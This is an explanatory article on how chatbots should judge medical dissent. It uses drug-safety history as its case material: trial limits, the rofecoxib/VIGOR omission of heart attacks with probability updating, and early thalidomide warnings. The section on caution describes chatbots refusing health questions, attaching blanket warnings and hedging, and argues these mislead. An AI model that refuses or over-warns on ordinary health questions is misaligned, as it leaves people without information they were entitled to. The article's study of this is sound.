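# How Language Models Should Treat Medical Dissent, Judged by the Record of Drug Warnings

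## Medical dissent, drug warnings and the caution of language models

Medical dissent is a claim, right or wrong, about a treatment or disease that contradicts the position of official bodies or most specialists at the time. Some dissent has been an early warning of real harm, as when doctors first suspected that thalidomide, a sedative of the late 1950s, deformed unborn children. Much of the rest has been health misinformation, meaning claims that were false or misleading on the best evidence available at the time. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, now receive both kinds of claim, often from people who have been prescribed a drug.

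One such question is "Is my doctor hiding the risk of this drug?" A chatbot can fail the person who asks it in two ways. If the drug does cause the suspected harm and the chatbot replies that it is safe and the doctor knows best, the person goes on taking it. This is a missed warning, the error of dismissing or hiding a true safety claim. If the drug does not cause that harm and the chatbot agrees that something looks wrong, the person may stop a medicine they need. This is a false alarm, the error of endorsing or spreading a false safety claim. A general rule cannot prevent both errors, because a model that always sides with the official position will miss every true warning, and one that always sides with the challenger will spread every false one. The model has to judge the particular claim, which takes some knowledge of how drug harms are discovered.

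### How many people ask

*From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 US adults from June 2026. In the survey, 34% said they use chatbots for at least one of eight health reasons. A quarter of all adults use them to work out what is causing symptoms, 22% to learn about treatments and 15% to help decide whether to see a doctor. Only 5% of these health users called the information unhelpful. The eight reasons do not include checking a claim against official advice, so the survey does not measure how many people bring medical dissent to a chatbot.

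KFF (2026), a US health policy research organisation, found that 29% of adults use AI for health information at least monthly, up from 17% in June 2024. NORC's *One Year Later, Use of AI for Health Information Jumps* found the biggest increases among first-time users and adults aged 45 and older, an age at which people start to take more medicines. Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* analysed 3.4 million ChatGPT conversations shared by 65,689 US adults. About one in ten conversations was mainly about health, more than on any other subject, and the share peaked at about one in eight around five and six in the morning. The participants were volunteers rather than a random sample, so the exact shares may not hold for everyone.

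KFF's survey also found that 35% of adults who use AI for health advice at least weekly think it "probably" or "definitely" true that the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine has been proven to cause autism, compared with 20% of adults who never use AI this way (*Update on Common Vaccine Myths*, 2026). The link held after KFF controlled for age, race and ethnicity, education and partisanship, but it is still a correlation and does not show which came first. Chatbots may have misled some people, but people who already doubted vaccines may also prefer a chatbot to a doctor. Distrust of doctors could also lead people both to ask AI for health advice and to believe the autism claim. According to KFF's press release (2026), 39% of adults without a health provider they trust accept the claim, compared with 24% of those with one, and the controls KFF names do not include that trust. The gap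 between frequent users and non-users was also wider for social media (37% against 16%) than for AI.

In the same poll, at least half of adults chose "probably true" or "probably false" over a definite answer on each of the four myths KFF tested. This result may matter more for designing a chatbot's replies, because the person asking is more likely to be unsure than convinced.

### What trials before approval can miss

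Regulators approve most drugs based on randomised trials, in which chance decides who receives the drug and who receives a placebo or another treatment. Singh and Loke explain in *Drug safety assessment in clinical trials* (2012) that researchers design these trials mainly to find out whether a drug works, keep them fairly small and short, and leave out patients at high risk. As a result, a drug that harms people can pass every trial even when researchers run the trials honestly.

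The smaller a trial, the more likely it is to miss a rare harm. If a harm strikes each patient with probability *p*, the chance that all *n* patients escape it is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting that chance at 5% gives a *p* of about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. When no cases appear among *n* patients, the true rate could still be as high as 3/*n*, at the usual 95% confidence. A trial in which 3,000 people take a drug and none suffers liver failure is therefore consistent with a rate of 1 in 1,000. If two million people then take the drug, that could mean as many as 2,000 cases, though the true number may be zero. "No cases in the trials" is thus much weaker reassurance than it sounds. If a harm strikes 1 patient in 10,000, a trial of that size would see no cases about 74% of the time.

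The rule applies to events that almost never happen without the drug. Heart attacks are common enough without it that extra cases are hard to tell from ordinary ones. Suppose 1% of patients would have a heart attack during a trial without the drug, and the drug raises this to 1.5%. With 1,500 people in each group, the researchers would expect about 15 heart attacks on placebo and 22 or 23 on the drug, a difference that chance could easily produce. They would probably find no statistically significant increase, even though the drug had raised the risk by half.

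Short trials also miss delayed harms. A six-month study cannot detect a cancer that takes three years to appear. Trials can also miss harms confined to a subgroup. If only 5% of patients are vulnerable, a trial of 3,000 includes 150 of them, and even if none of them is harmed, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 1 in 50 for the rate of harm in that group. If the trial excluded such patients, it sets no limit on their risk. Singh and Loke give the example of varenicline, a drug that helps people stop smoking. Heart disease and psychiatric illness are common among smokers, yet the trials before approval largely excluded people who had either.

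### From a report to a withdrawal

After a drug is approved, the search for harm usually starts with a spontaneous report, an account of a suspected side effect that a patient, clinician or company sends to a regulator or manufacturer. A single report proves very little, because people taking a medicine also fall ill for other reasons, so regulators look for patterns across many reports. One common method, disproportionality analysis, compares a harm's share of the reports on one drug with its share of the reports on all other drugs. If liver failure makes up 2% of the reports on one drug and 0.2% of the reports on all others, the tenfold excess is a signal, which means it suggests a new link between the drug and the harm strongly enough to justify investigation but does not prove it.

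*Leveraging real-world data for safety signal detection and risk management* (Gavin, Sundermann and Wieland, 2025) describes what happens after a safety signal is detected. Safety staff check that the signal is valid, rank it against other signals, recommend an action and communicate the plan. The weak point is the data. Reporting is mostly voluntary and most cases go unreported, so the number of patients who had the side effect is unknown. The number who took the drug is often unknown too, so a count of reports does not give a rate. Gavin and colleagues want regulators to fill the gap by linking insurance claims, pharmacy data and hospital records. They work for data and research-services companies, but the gap is real, and Singh and Loke also describe it.

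Reports are sometimes almost the only evidence needed to link a drug to a harm. After the epilepsy drug felbamate came on the market, doctors reported aplastic anaemia, a failure of the bone marrow, at several times the historical rate. The disease is so rare that a cluster of cases is hard to attribute to chance. Singh and Loke also cite a review which found that about two-thirds of the major safety actions the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) took in 2009 relied on spontaneous reports. So a chatbot that dismisses a claim because it rests "only" on case reports applies a stricter standard than the FDA does.

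More often, investigators use patient records or trials. Records are prone to confounding, the distortion that arises when the people who take a drug already differ from those who do not. Singh and Loke describe an example in diabetes. Doctors tend to prescribe metformin early and to reserve another class of drugs, the thiazolidinediones, for patients whose diabetes is poorly controlled. If patients on a thiazolidinedione then have more heart trouble, the cause may be the drug or the worse diabetes. Comparing two thiazolidinediones with each other largely avoids the problem, because doctors have no obvious reason to give one of them to sicker patients.

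Trials avoid most confounding, but a trial result can still alarm or reassure depending on how it is stated. In a large trial of the thiazolidinedione pioglitazone, 14 of 2,605 patients on the drug developed bladder cancer, against 5 of 2,633 in the control group. The relative risk, the rate in one group divided by the rate in the other, was 2.83, so the drug appeared to nearly triple the risk. The absolute risk rose from 0.19% to 0.54%, or about one extra case for every 290 people treated. Both figures are correct, but frightening headlines usually give the relative risk, and someone deciding whether to keep taking the drug needs the absolute one.

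Pioglitazone also shows how much a result can depend on one decision in the analysis. The trial's investigators judged that 11 of the 20 tumours they first counted had appeared too soon for the drug to be the cause, which left six cases against three. Singh and Loke put those early cases back, dropped one benign tumour and found a statistically significant increase. The increase was certainly a signal, but they call it conclusive proof, which seems too strong for 19 cases and a 95% confidence interval from 1.02, almost no effect, to 7.85.

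If the evidence holds up, the usual outcome is a change to the label, the official information that comes with the drug. US law lets the FDA add a warning when there is "reasonable evidence of a causal association", but Singh and Loke point out that nobody has settled how much evidence is reasonable. Stronger measures include a boxed warning, the most prominent kind on a US label, and a contraindication, which tells doctors not to give the drug to certain patients. Rarely, as a last step, a regulator or the maker withdraws the drug from sale. Most drugs with a confirmed harm stay on the market because the benefit still outweighs the harm for most patients.

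### Base rates and calibration

The base rate is the share of claims of a given kind that turn out to be true, before anyone examines the evidence for each one. If people bring a chatbot 100 claims of an unrecognised side effect and 5 later prove right, the base rate is 5%, and the chatbot should treat a similar claim made without evidence as about 5% likely to be true. Calibration is the match between stated confidence and results. If a model is well calibrated, about 70% of the claims it rates as 70% likely will prove true.

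A model needs to be well calibrated and also to give higher probabilities to claims with better evidence. If it answered "5%" to all 100 of those claims, it would be perfectly calibrated, but its answers wouldn't help anyone tell the five real dangers from the 95 mistakes.

### Four kinds of medical dissent

Which evidence counts as better depends on the dissenter's claim. One kind of dissent, the safety critique, claims that an accepted product causes harm and offers evidence that others can check. Studies done before approval can miss a rare or late harm, so pointing to them does not refute a critique that reports one.

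The claim that an accepted treatment does not work starts out weaker, because approval trials test efficacy, and the FDA generally expects significant results from two of them. The claim is strongest when a drug was approved on a surrogate endpoint, a laboratory measure that stands in for the outcome patients care about. Drugs for type 2 diabetes, for example, are approved for lowering blood sugar. Yet Singh and Loke cite three large, long trials in which intensive control of blood sugar did not show a benefit for the heart, and one large trial that found more deaths. A critic can seriously argue that a drug improves the laboratory measure without helping patients, but the claim that it does nothing at all usually contradicts the trials directly.

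A third kind of dissent holds that a rejected or unapproved treatment works. Stories of recovery are poor evidence for this because many illnesses improve without treatment, so the person making the claim needs a controlled trial. Stories of harm can still start a sound investigation when the harm is unusual, such as bone marrow failure after taking a pill. This kind of dissent also carries a different danger, because someone who accepts the claim may give up a treatment that works.

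Another claim is that companies, regulators or doctors are hiding the evidence as a whole. This claim is about people's conduct, and documents can settle it in particular cases, such as when a trial went unpublished or a journal article left out deaths. Selective reporting does happen, and Singh and Loke list it among the standing problems of drug safety research. But the general claim is nearly impossible to test, because a believer can treat every reassuring study as part of the cover-up. A language model can reply usefully by asking which study and result the person means, and who held the data.

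The question about the doctor contains two claims, one of harm and one of concealment, and one can be true while the other is false. Singh and Loke date the pioglitazone trial data to 2005, nearly five years before patients and clinicians received a warning about bladder cancer. A doctor who did not mention that risk in 2007 was most likely not hiding it, because doctors had not yet been warned either.

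### What caution means in a model

People often call a chatbot cautious when it refuses to answer, attaches warnings, hedges or repeats official advice. Any of these can mislead.

A model that refuses a health question normally tells the person to see a doctor, and many never do. In a poll from early 2026, 58% of adults who had used AI for physical health advice later followed up with a doctor or other provider (KFF, 2026). About one in five users of AI for health said a major reason they used it was that they could not afford a provider, and a similar share had no regular provider or could not get an appointment. "Ask your doctor" is also a strange reply to someone who wants to know whether the doctor is being honest. A person who already suspects concealment may take the refusal as confirmation.

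When every answer carries the same warning, the warning no longer helps readers tell a dangerous drug from a mild one. Listing every side effect on the label without saying how common each one is can instead alarm readers needlessly.

A hedged claim expresses a degree of confidence, which can be badly calibrated even when the claim sounds modest. Saying that "some studies suggest a link" between the MMR vaccine and autism, and that others do not, presents a false claim as an open question. The same wording makes a real danger look doubtful when it is used for a well-documented side effect.

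Repeating official advice usually gives the right answer, so its failures are hard to notice. They occur in the months or years when the evidence has changed but the official warnings have not. A model that repeated only the formal warnings about pioglitazone in 2007 would have left out bladder cancer, although animal studies had pointed to it before the drug was approved. A model that repeated the label of the painkiller rofecoxib before its withdrawal in 2004 would have understated a heart risk that some researchers already suspected.

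## How the danger of rofecoxib came to light

Merck, a US drug company, sold rofecoxib as Vioxx from May 1999 until 30 September 2004, when it withdrew the drug because of heart attacks and strokes. By then an estimated 80 million people had taken it, mostly for arthritis and other pain. Evidence of the danger had been in medical journals and FDA files for almost four years. Cardiologists, epidemiologists and the FDA's own reviewers pointed to it, while Merck kept telling doctors that the drug was safe for the heart.

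### Why the drug might harm the heart

Rofecoxib is a nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug (NSAID), like ibuprofen and naproxen. These drugs relieve pain by blocking cyclooxygenase (COX), an enzyme with two main forms. COX-1 helps protect the stomach lining. It also produces thromboxane in platelets, the blood cells that start a clot, and thromboxane makes them clump. COX-2 produces substances that cause pain and inflammation, but also prostacyclin, which widens blood vessels and stops platelets from clumping. Older NSAIDs block both forms and can cause ulcers and bleeding. Merck designed rofecoxib to block only COX-2 so that it would not harm the stomach.

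That selectivity could also harm the heart. A drug that blocks only COX-2 lowers prostacyclin but not thromboxane, which makes clotting more likely, and a clot in a coronary artery causes a heart attack. Alternatively, rofecoxib might do the heart no harm but lack the protection of some older NSAIDs, which inhibit platelets much as aspirin does. Patients who switched to it would then be no worse off than people taking nothing. Much of the later argument was about whether rofecoxib caused heart attacks or merely failed to prevent them.

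Merck's scientists had considered both possibilities before the drug went on sale. *FDA, Merck, and Vioxx* (2005) records a Senate Finance Committee hearing in November 2004, for which witnesses had read internal company documents. Bruce Psaty, an epidemiologist at the University of Washington, said the scientists were concerned about lost protection by November 1996 and knew of the effect on blood vessels by April 1998. Gurkipal Singh, a Stanford researcher and former Merck consultant (not the Singh of Singh and Loke), described e-mails from early 1997 about keeping people with weak hearts out of the trials. One scientist warned that if a trial barred aspirin, extra heart attacks on rofecoxib might "kill the drug".

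When the FDA approved rofecoxib, only 371 patients had taken 12.5 mg a day for at least a year, and only 381 had taken 25 mg a day for that long. With so few patients, even a doubling of heart attacks would have been hard to tell from chance. The FDA medical officer reviewing the application noticed that in six-week trials, clotting events were more frequent on rofecoxib than on placebo, and she wrote that a larger database was needed. Few prescribing doctors knew of her comment. Those who did had good reason to want a large trial, but not yet to call the drug dangerous.

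### VIGOR and the three missing heart attacks

Merck was already running a large trial, called VIGOR, but had designed it to show that rofecoxib caused less stomach damage than naproxen, an older NSAID. *Comparison of Upper Gastrointestinal Toxicity of Rofecoxib and Naproxen* (Bombardier, Laine and colleagues, 2000) reported the results in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Investigators in 22 countries randomly assigned 8,076 people with rheumatoid arthritis to one of the two drugs. The 4,047 people in the rofecoxib group took 50 mg a day, twice the highest dose approved for long-term use, and the 4,029 in the naproxen group took a standard dose. Neither the patients nor their doctors knew who was taking which drug. The trial excluded people who needed aspirin and had no placebo group. Investigators followed half of the patients for nine months or longer.

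Rofecoxib was easier on the stomach than naproxen, with 2.1 confirmed ulcers, bleeds and similar events per 100 patient-years against 4.5. (A patient-year is one patient followed for one year.) But heart attacks were more common on rofecoxib. Bombardier and colleagues reported them only as percentages, 0.4% on rofecoxib and 0.1% on naproxen, and presented the difference as a lower risk on naproxen. They found a cardiovascular death rate of 0.2% in both groups.

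Their paper left out three heart attacks, all in the rofecoxib group. The journal's editors, Curfman, Morrissey and Drazen (2005), in *Expression of Concern*, later set out the counts with and without them:

| | Rofecoxib: heart attacks (patient-years) | Naproxen: heart attacks (patient-years) | Relative risk (95% confidence interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| As published, November 2000 | 17 (2,315) | 4 (2,316) | 4.25 (1.39–17.37) |
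| With the three missing cases | 20 (2,698) | 4 (2,699) | 5.00 (1.68–20.13) |

With all the cases included, there were 0.74 heart attacks per 100 patient-years on rofecoxib and 0.15 on naproxen, a difference of about six heart attacks for every 1,000 patients treated for a year. Over the same period rofecoxib would have prevented about 24 stomach and gut events, eight of them serious. Psaty told the Senate Finance Committee that this was a difficult trade, because patients usually recover completely from a stomach event, while about a quarter of heart attacks are fatal.

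Chance is a poor explanation for the gap. If the two drugs carried the same risk, each of the 24 heart attacks would have been equally likely to occur in either group, and a split at least as uneven as 20 to 4 would happen in about one trial in 650.

A memo of 5 July 2000, which emerged in lawsuits against Merck, showed that at least two of the paper's authors knew about the three extra heart attacks more than four months before publication. Curfman and colleagues also found that someone had deleted other cardiovascular data from the manuscript two days before it was first submitted. The authors replied that the three heart attacks had occurred after a preset cut-off date, and that including them would not have changed the paper's conclusions. The editors answered that the paper never mentioned this date, and that it was earlier than the cut-off for stomach events, so the paper counted benefits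 for longer than harms. The editors had known of the extra heart attacks since 2001, when the FDA made them public, but until November 2005 they assumed the authors had learned of them too late to include them.

The omission changed the overall ratio only a little. It mattered more for patients who had no medical reason to take aspirin, among whom Bombardier and colleagues had reported no significant difference. Including the three omitted cases raised the relative risk in that group from 2.25 to 3.00. The increased risk was still not statistically significant (the confidence interval ran from 0.91 to 12.78), but the result gave little support to the idea that only high-risk patients were in danger.

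### Could naproxen have protected the heart?

Without a placebo group, VIGOR could not show whether rofecoxib caused heart attacks or naproxen prevented them. Merck argued that naproxen prevented them, and there was some evidence for this. *Risk of Cardiovascular Events Associated With Selective COX-2 Inhibitors* (Mukherjee, Nissen and Topol, 2001) reported that naproxen blocked 93% of platelet clumping in laboratory tests, about the same as low-dose aspirin. It also cited a trial in which flurbiprofen, another NSAID, cut heart attacks by 70% compared with placebo.

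The difficulty is that naproxen would have had to work about three times as well as aspirin. If rofecoxib did nothing to the heart, the rofecoxib group shows the normal rate of heart attacks, and naproxen must have cut that rate from 0.74 to 0.15 per 100 patient-years, a reduction of 80%. Even the published count of 17 requires a reduction of 76%. Four heart attacks are too few to fix the naproxen rate precisely. At the lower end of the confidence interval, a relative risk of 1.68, a reduction of 40% would be enough, but that is still more than aspirin usually achieves.

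Later research found much less protection from naproxen. A 2004 analysis of 11 studies of patient records put the reduction in heart attacks at 14%, and the studies Merck had funded tended to report a larger reduction than the others. I.M. Matters (2013), a newsletter for internists, described a pooled analysis of trials in which naproxen changed the rate of major vascular events by only 7% compared with placebo, a difference well within chance. Coxibs, the class that includes rofecoxib, raised the rate by 37%. If naproxen cuts heart attacks by 14%, rofecoxib would have had to multiply the risk by 4.3 (5 × 0.86) to produce the fivefold difference seen in VIGOR. Naproxen may explain a small part of that difference.

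### The critics of 2001

In February 2001 an FDA advisory committee discussed VIGOR in public, and the agency released its reviews of the data. Mukherjee, Nissen and Topol, cardiologists at the Cleveland Clinic, used those reviews for an analysis published in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* that August. They counted strokes, unstable angina and sudden deaths as well as heart attacks, and found that 45 patients on rofecoxib had one of these events, compared with 20 on naproxen, a relative risk of 2.38 (1.39–4.00).

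VIGOR had no placebo group, so Mukherjee and colleagues used the placebo groups from four trials of aspirin in healthy people. The heart attack rate in those groups was 0.52% a year, compared with 0.74% on rofecoxib. This comparison was the weakest part of the paper, and they acknowledged the problem. Rheumatoid arthritis raises the risk of a heart attack, so VIGOR patients would have had more heart attacks on any drug. On the other hand, the aspirin trials enrolled mostly men, and four in five VIGOR patients were women. Taken at face value, the comparison helps Merck, because the rate on naproxen was about 70% below the placebo rate and the rate on rofecoxib only about 40% above it.

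The paper also wrongly states that none of the patients with a medical reason to take aspirin had a heart attack. The journal editors' counts show eight, all on rofecoxib. The paper's search of spontaneous reports found 26 heart attacks on rofecoxib and 37 on celecoxib, a rival COX-2 drug, but heart attacks are too common for such counts to point to a cause.

Mukherjee and colleagues concluded only that the data raised "a cautionary flag". They noted that nobody had planned these comparisons in advance and said that settling the question would require a new randomised trial. In the meantime they urged caution in patients at risk of heart disease, advice they repeated that November in *Point and Counterpoint*. They were also more careful than some later critics. David Graham, an FDA drug-safety scientist, told the Senate that heart attacks had increased nearly sevenfold in Study 090, an earlier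 Merck trial. Mukherjee and colleagues counted all serious cardiovascular events in that trial and found six among 390 patients on rofecoxib, two among 392 on another NSAID and one among 196 on placebo. The rate on rofecoxib was three times that in either comparison group, but nine events are too few to support a conclusion.

Other doctors disagreed with them in print, in an ordinary scientific dispute over trial data that both sides could read. *COX-2 Inhibitors and Cardiovascular Disease*, a commentary on their paper, concluded that the risk was probably no greater than with most standard NSAIDs and that doctors had no reason to change their prescribing. In *COX-2 Inhibitors and Cardiovascular Risk*, an editorial in the Cleveland Clinic's own journal, Mandell (2001) asked what a practising physician should do while the answer was uncertain.

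Merck issued a press release confirming rofecoxib's good cardiovascular safety, according to CORDIS's *Vioxx linked with risk of cardiovascular disease*. In September 2001 the FDA publicly contradicted that reassurance, sending Merck's chief executive a warning letter objecting that the company's promotion played down the four- to fivefold increase in heart attacks in VIGOR. Merck did take one protective step after VIGOR by letting patients in its other trials take low-dose aspirin.

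### From the new label to the withdrawal

The FDA received the VIGOR results in June 2000, but the label did not mention the trial's heart attacks until April 2002, after long negotiations with Merck. The FDA put the heart attack data under "Precautions", although its cardiology reviewer had recommended the more prominent "Warnings". Graham testified that the label change had no effect on how often doctors prescribed the high dose.

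Researchers meanwhile turned to patient records. A study published in 2002 found more heart disease among people taking high doses of rofecoxib, and another in March 2004 found more heart attacks among people taking rofecoxib than among those taking celecoxib. Three studies found that naproxen had a protective effect, but three others did not. According to Graham, Merck had also held, since at least November 2003, the results of an unpublished study showing a raised risk.

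Graham's own study, *Risk of acute myocardial infarction and sudden cardiac death* (Graham, Campen and colleagues, 2005), used the records of Kaiser Permanente, a large health-care organisation in California. Of 1.4 million people who had filled a prescription for an NSAID, 8,143 had a heart attack or died suddenly of heart disease. Graham and colleagues matched these cases with people of the same age and sex who had had neither, then compared what each group had been taking at the time. After adjustment for other risks, the odds of a heart attack or sudden death were 59% higher on rofecoxib than on celecoxib. Above 25 mg a day they were 3.6 times as high, though this figure is based on only ten cases and eight controls.

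The result depends partly on the comparison group. Compared with people who had stopped taking NSAIDs, those on rofecoxib had a 34% higher risk, though the confidence interval (0.98–1.82) just included no effect. The evidence on naproxen was more useful. People taking it had slightly more heart attacks than those who had stopped taking NSAIDs, but they should have had far fewer if the naproxen explanation was right. Graham presented these findings at a conference in France in August 2004.

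The APPROVe trial, which compared rofecoxib with placebo, settled the question. It tested whether the drug could prevent growths in the bowel from coming back. Its final analysis, *Cardiovascular events associated with rofecoxib* (2008), covers 2,587 patients assigned to 25 mg a day or placebo. Those on rofecoxib had 1.50 heart attacks, strokes and other clotting events per 100 patient-years, against 0.78 on placebo, a relative risk of 1.92. That is about one extra event for every 140 people treated for a year, at half the dose used in VIGOR. Because the comparison was with placebo, naproxen could not explain the difference. Merck learned of the trial's results on 23 September 2004 and withdrew the drug a week later.

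Merck said the danger appeared only after 18 months of use. Psaty told the Senate that the data could not show with confidence when the danger began.

### Was the evidence there in 2000?

Five weeks after the withdrawal, Jüni, Nartey and colleagues (2004) argued in *Risk of cardiovascular events and rofecoxib* that Merck should have acted years earlier. They used a cumulative meta-analysis, which adds trials in the order their data became available and recalculates the combined result each time. By the end of 2000, the trials included 20,742 patients and 52 heart attacks. The relative risk of heart attack on rofecoxib was 2.30 (1.22–4.33), and data from 2001 barely changed it.

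This combined figure mixes different comparisons. Across all the trials, the relative risk was 2.93 against naproxen, 1.55 against other NSAIDs and 1.04 against placebo. Jüni and colleagues correctly pointed out that these differences could be due to chance, but with only 64 heart attacks in total, their test could easily have missed a real difference. Their analysis shows that by 2000, patients on rofecoxib were having more heart attacks than patients in the comparison groups taken together, but not that they were having more than they would have had on no drug.

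Merck said it "absolutely disagrees" that it had failed to monitor the drug or disclose its risks, according to Swissinfo's *Vioxx dangers were evident four years ago*. According to *Kunne Vioxx ha vært trukket tidligere?* (2005), a commentary in the Norwegian Medical Association's journal, the Swedish medicines agency found that Jüni and colleagues had left out relevant data, and that no controlled data before APPROVe had indicated a difference from placebo. Merck's placebo-controlled trials in almost 3,000 patients with Alzheimer's disease had found no increase in cardiovascular events, though more patients died on rofecoxib than on placebo.

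Merck's chief executive, Raymond Gilmartin, had also told the Senate that earlier trials showed no difference from placebo. ABC News' *Vioxx Problems Known Years Before Recall* reports that the researcher Joseph Ross and colleagues tested that statement in 2009, using 30 of Merck's placebo-controlled trials, some of them unpublished, with 20,152 patients. They found that the combined rate of deaths from any cause and clotting events was 2.18 times as high on rofecoxib by December 2000, though the confidence interval included no effect (0.93–5.81). The ratio was 1.35 (1.00–1.96) by June 2001 and 1.39 (1.07–1.80) by April 2002.

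In a letter printed in The Irish Times as *Nothing is more important than patient safety*, Merck replied that Ross and colleagues were paid consultants to lawyers suing the company and had used unreliable methods. The payments are a reason to check the analysis closely, but they do not make it wrong, and APPROVe's results were consistent with it. Together with the Swedish objection, the analysis suggests that Merck could have seen a difference from placebo by 2001 or 2002, while outsiders could not because they lacked the full trial data.

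### How many people rofecoxib harmed

Graham told the Senate Finance Committee that rofecoxib had caused between 88,000 and 139,000 heart attacks and sudden cardiac deaths in the United States, and that 30% to 40% of the people affected had probably died. Such an estimate is the product of three numbers: the patient-years of use, the normal rate of heart attacks, and the relative risk minus one. If ten in every 1,000 patients normally have a heart attack each year, a drug that doubles the risk causes 10,000 extra heart attacks per million patient-years, and one that raises it by half causes 5,000.

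The estimated number of cases therefore depends heavily on the choice of relative risk. Graham's range used the risks from VIGOR and APPROVe, whereas the first report of the Kaiser study had estimated nearly 28,000 cases. Topol estimated 160,000. When a journal published the Kaiser study in early 2005, FDAnews covered it under the headline *Up To 140,000 Serious Vioxx Cases Found by Controversial Graham Study*.

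There are good reasons to doubt the higher figures. The ratio in VIGOR compares rofecoxib with naproxen and is based on 24 heart attacks. If Merck was right that the danger began only after 18 months, the calculation should exclude people who took the drug for a few weeks. But patients in ordinary practice were sicker than those in the trials, so the same relative risk would harm many more of them. Among rofecoxib users in Tennessee's Medicaid programme, more than 40% had a history of cardiovascular disease, and the rate of heart attacks was about eight times that in the trials' control groups. Psaty thought that tens of thousands of patients might have been harmed. That seems the safest summary, because the evidence does not support a more precise number.

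### Pressure on the critics

Gurkipal Singh testified that after VIGOR he repeatedly asked Merck for more safety data and did not get it. To represent the missing data, he added a slide of a man hiding under a blanket to his lectures. Merck then warned him of serious consequences, he said, and a senior vice president, Louis Sherwood, phoned several of Singh's superiors at Stanford to complain. Stanford protested to Gilmartin, and the threats stopped at once. Singh credited Gilmartin with this and said Merck had shared data promptly ever since.

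Graham, who worked at the FDA, had concluded that patients should not take the high dose, and he testified that managers there pressed him to change that conclusion. One recommended barring him from presenting the study. The head of the office that approves new drugs suggested in an e-mail that he change the conclusion because the FDA was not considering a warning against the high dose. At a meeting on 22 September 2004, eight days before Merck withdrew the drug, a manager called the study a "scientific rumor".

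However, the FDA had paid for the study and for Graham's trip to France to present it. The managers also had some reason to want further review, since Graham and his colleagues later revised the version that the FDA posted online because they had misapplied the rules on who could be included. Sandra Kweder, who testified for the FDA, said the agency had worked with Merck to inform doctors and had pushed for the long trials that exposed the risk. That defence does not explain why a warning about a fivefold difference took 22 months to reach the label.

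### What confidence the evidence justified

Before VIGOR, a fair starting probability that rofecoxib causes heart attacks, compared with taking nothing, might have been 20%. The theory about prostacyclin was plausible, but many plausible theories of harm turn out to be wrong.

In November 2000 a reader could compare two explanations of the heart attacks in VIGOR, that rofecoxib was harmless or that it doubled the risk. Assuming that naproxen cuts heart attacks by 30%, roughly as aspirin does, about 59% of them should occur in the rofecoxib group if rofecoxib is harmless and about 74% if it doubles the risk. The published split, 17 on rofecoxib and 4 on naproxen, is about eight times as probable if rofecoxib doubles the risk (a likelihood ratio of about eight). A reader who had given the doubled risk a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4, would multiply those odds by eight to get 2 to 1, or about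 67%. A reader who started at 10% would reach 47%.

The result depends on how much naproxen could plausibly protect against heart attacks. If it cut them by 70%, as flurbiprofen had in one trial, the VIGOR result would be about equally likely under either explanation, and the probability would stay near 20%. So the evidence was not yet strong enough to say that rofecoxib causes heart attacks, but it justified telling patients that people on rofecoxib had about four times as many heart attacks as people on naproxen, that Merck's explanation required an unusually large benefit from naproxen, and that older painkillers worked as well.

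By August 2001 the FDA had published the three missing cases. They bring the split to 20 to 4, which raises the likelihood ratio to about 16 and the probability to about 80%. The paper by Mukherjee and colleagues should not raise the probability much further, because its main evidence came from the same trial. The 80% applies to the 50 mg dose used in VIGOR, and confidence in the danger at ordinary doses should have been lower.

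By mid-2004, before Graham presented his study, other research on patient records had linked high doses of rofecoxib to heart disease, and several studies had found no evidence that naproxen protects the heart. It would have been reasonable to be about 90% confident that high doses raised the risk of heart disease. For 25 mg or less, about 75% seems fair, since there was less evidence and the Alzheimer's trials had found no increase in cardiovascular events. The FDA's managers still saw no safety problem that needed action, and about two million people were taking the drug.

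## Thalidomide and other withdrawals

Researchers established the danger of rofecoxib mainly through large trials. Doctors discovered thalidomide's harm by repeatedly noticing the same rare deformity, and other warnings have started with patient records or spontaneous reports. A withdrawal does not prove that a warning was right, because a company may withdraw a safe drug to escape lawsuits and bad publicity.

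### Thalidomide and nerve damage

The West German company Chemie Grünenthal launched thalidomide as the sedative Contergan in November 1957 and advertised it as completely harmless. Its main evidence was that enormous doses did not kill mice. As Botting explains in *The History of Thalidomide*, the company's researchers never measured how much of the drug reached the blood. George Somers, chief pharmacologist at Distillers, which sold thalidomide in Britain and Australia, warned that the drug might seem harmless only because the body absorbed so little. He later found that a finely ground form in sugar solution was highly toxic to mice. Grünenthal had just put such a preparation on sale for children. Nobody had given thalidomide to pregnant animals, although the developer of another sedative, meprobamate, had already bred treated rats and examined their young.

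From April 1959 pharmacists and doctors told Grünenthal about patients with cold hands and feet, tingling and giddiness. That October a neurologist named Voss asked the company whether Contergan could damage nerves, because three patients who had taken it for a year had developed nerve disease. Grünenthal replied that "no such side effects have come to our notice". Company representatives pressed another neurologist, Frenkel, to withdraw or delay a paper describing 20 patients. Frenkel refused, but the paper did not appear until May 1961. The first published report was a letter from a Scottish doctor, Leslie Florence, in the *British Medical Journal* of 31 December 1960. Florence's four patients had taken thalidomide for 18 months or more, and their symptoms eased but did not disappear when they stopped. By the end of May 1961 doctors had linked at least 1,300 cases of nerve damage to the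 drug, and Grünenthal moved to have it sold only on prescription.

Although these reports did not mention pregnancy, they refuted the claim that the drug was harmless, and one of them changed how the US regulator treated it.

### What Frances Kelsey objected to

The US company William S. Merrell applied to the FDA in September 1960 for permission to sell thalidomide. The agency gave the application to Frances Kelsey, a medical officer who had started the month before, because a sleeping pill looked like an easy case. If the FDA raised no objection within 60 days, the company could start selling the drug.

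Kelsey described the objections in reminiscences published by the FDA. Merrell had sent reports from about thirty doctors, but most were closer to testimonials than studies, and the reports did not support the company's glowing claims. The FDA's chemist, who read German, found mistakes in Merrell's translations and unsettled questions about the chemistry. The agency's pharmacologist asked how much of the drug the body absorbed, information that Somers had also noticed was missing. The FDA told Merrell that the application was incomplete, and said so again when the company submitted more material.

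In early 1961 Kelsey read Florence's letter. Severe nerve damage did not seem like a side effect a simple sleeping pill should have, and Merrell had not mentioned it. In May Kelsey wrote to the company that the applicant had to prove the drug safe and that Merrell had not "forthrightly disclosed" the problem, according to UChicago Medicine's *How a courageous physician-scientist saved the U.S. from a birth-defects catastrophe*. Merrell's representative, Joseph Murray, called the letter "somewhat libelous" and complained to Kelsey's superior, who supported her.

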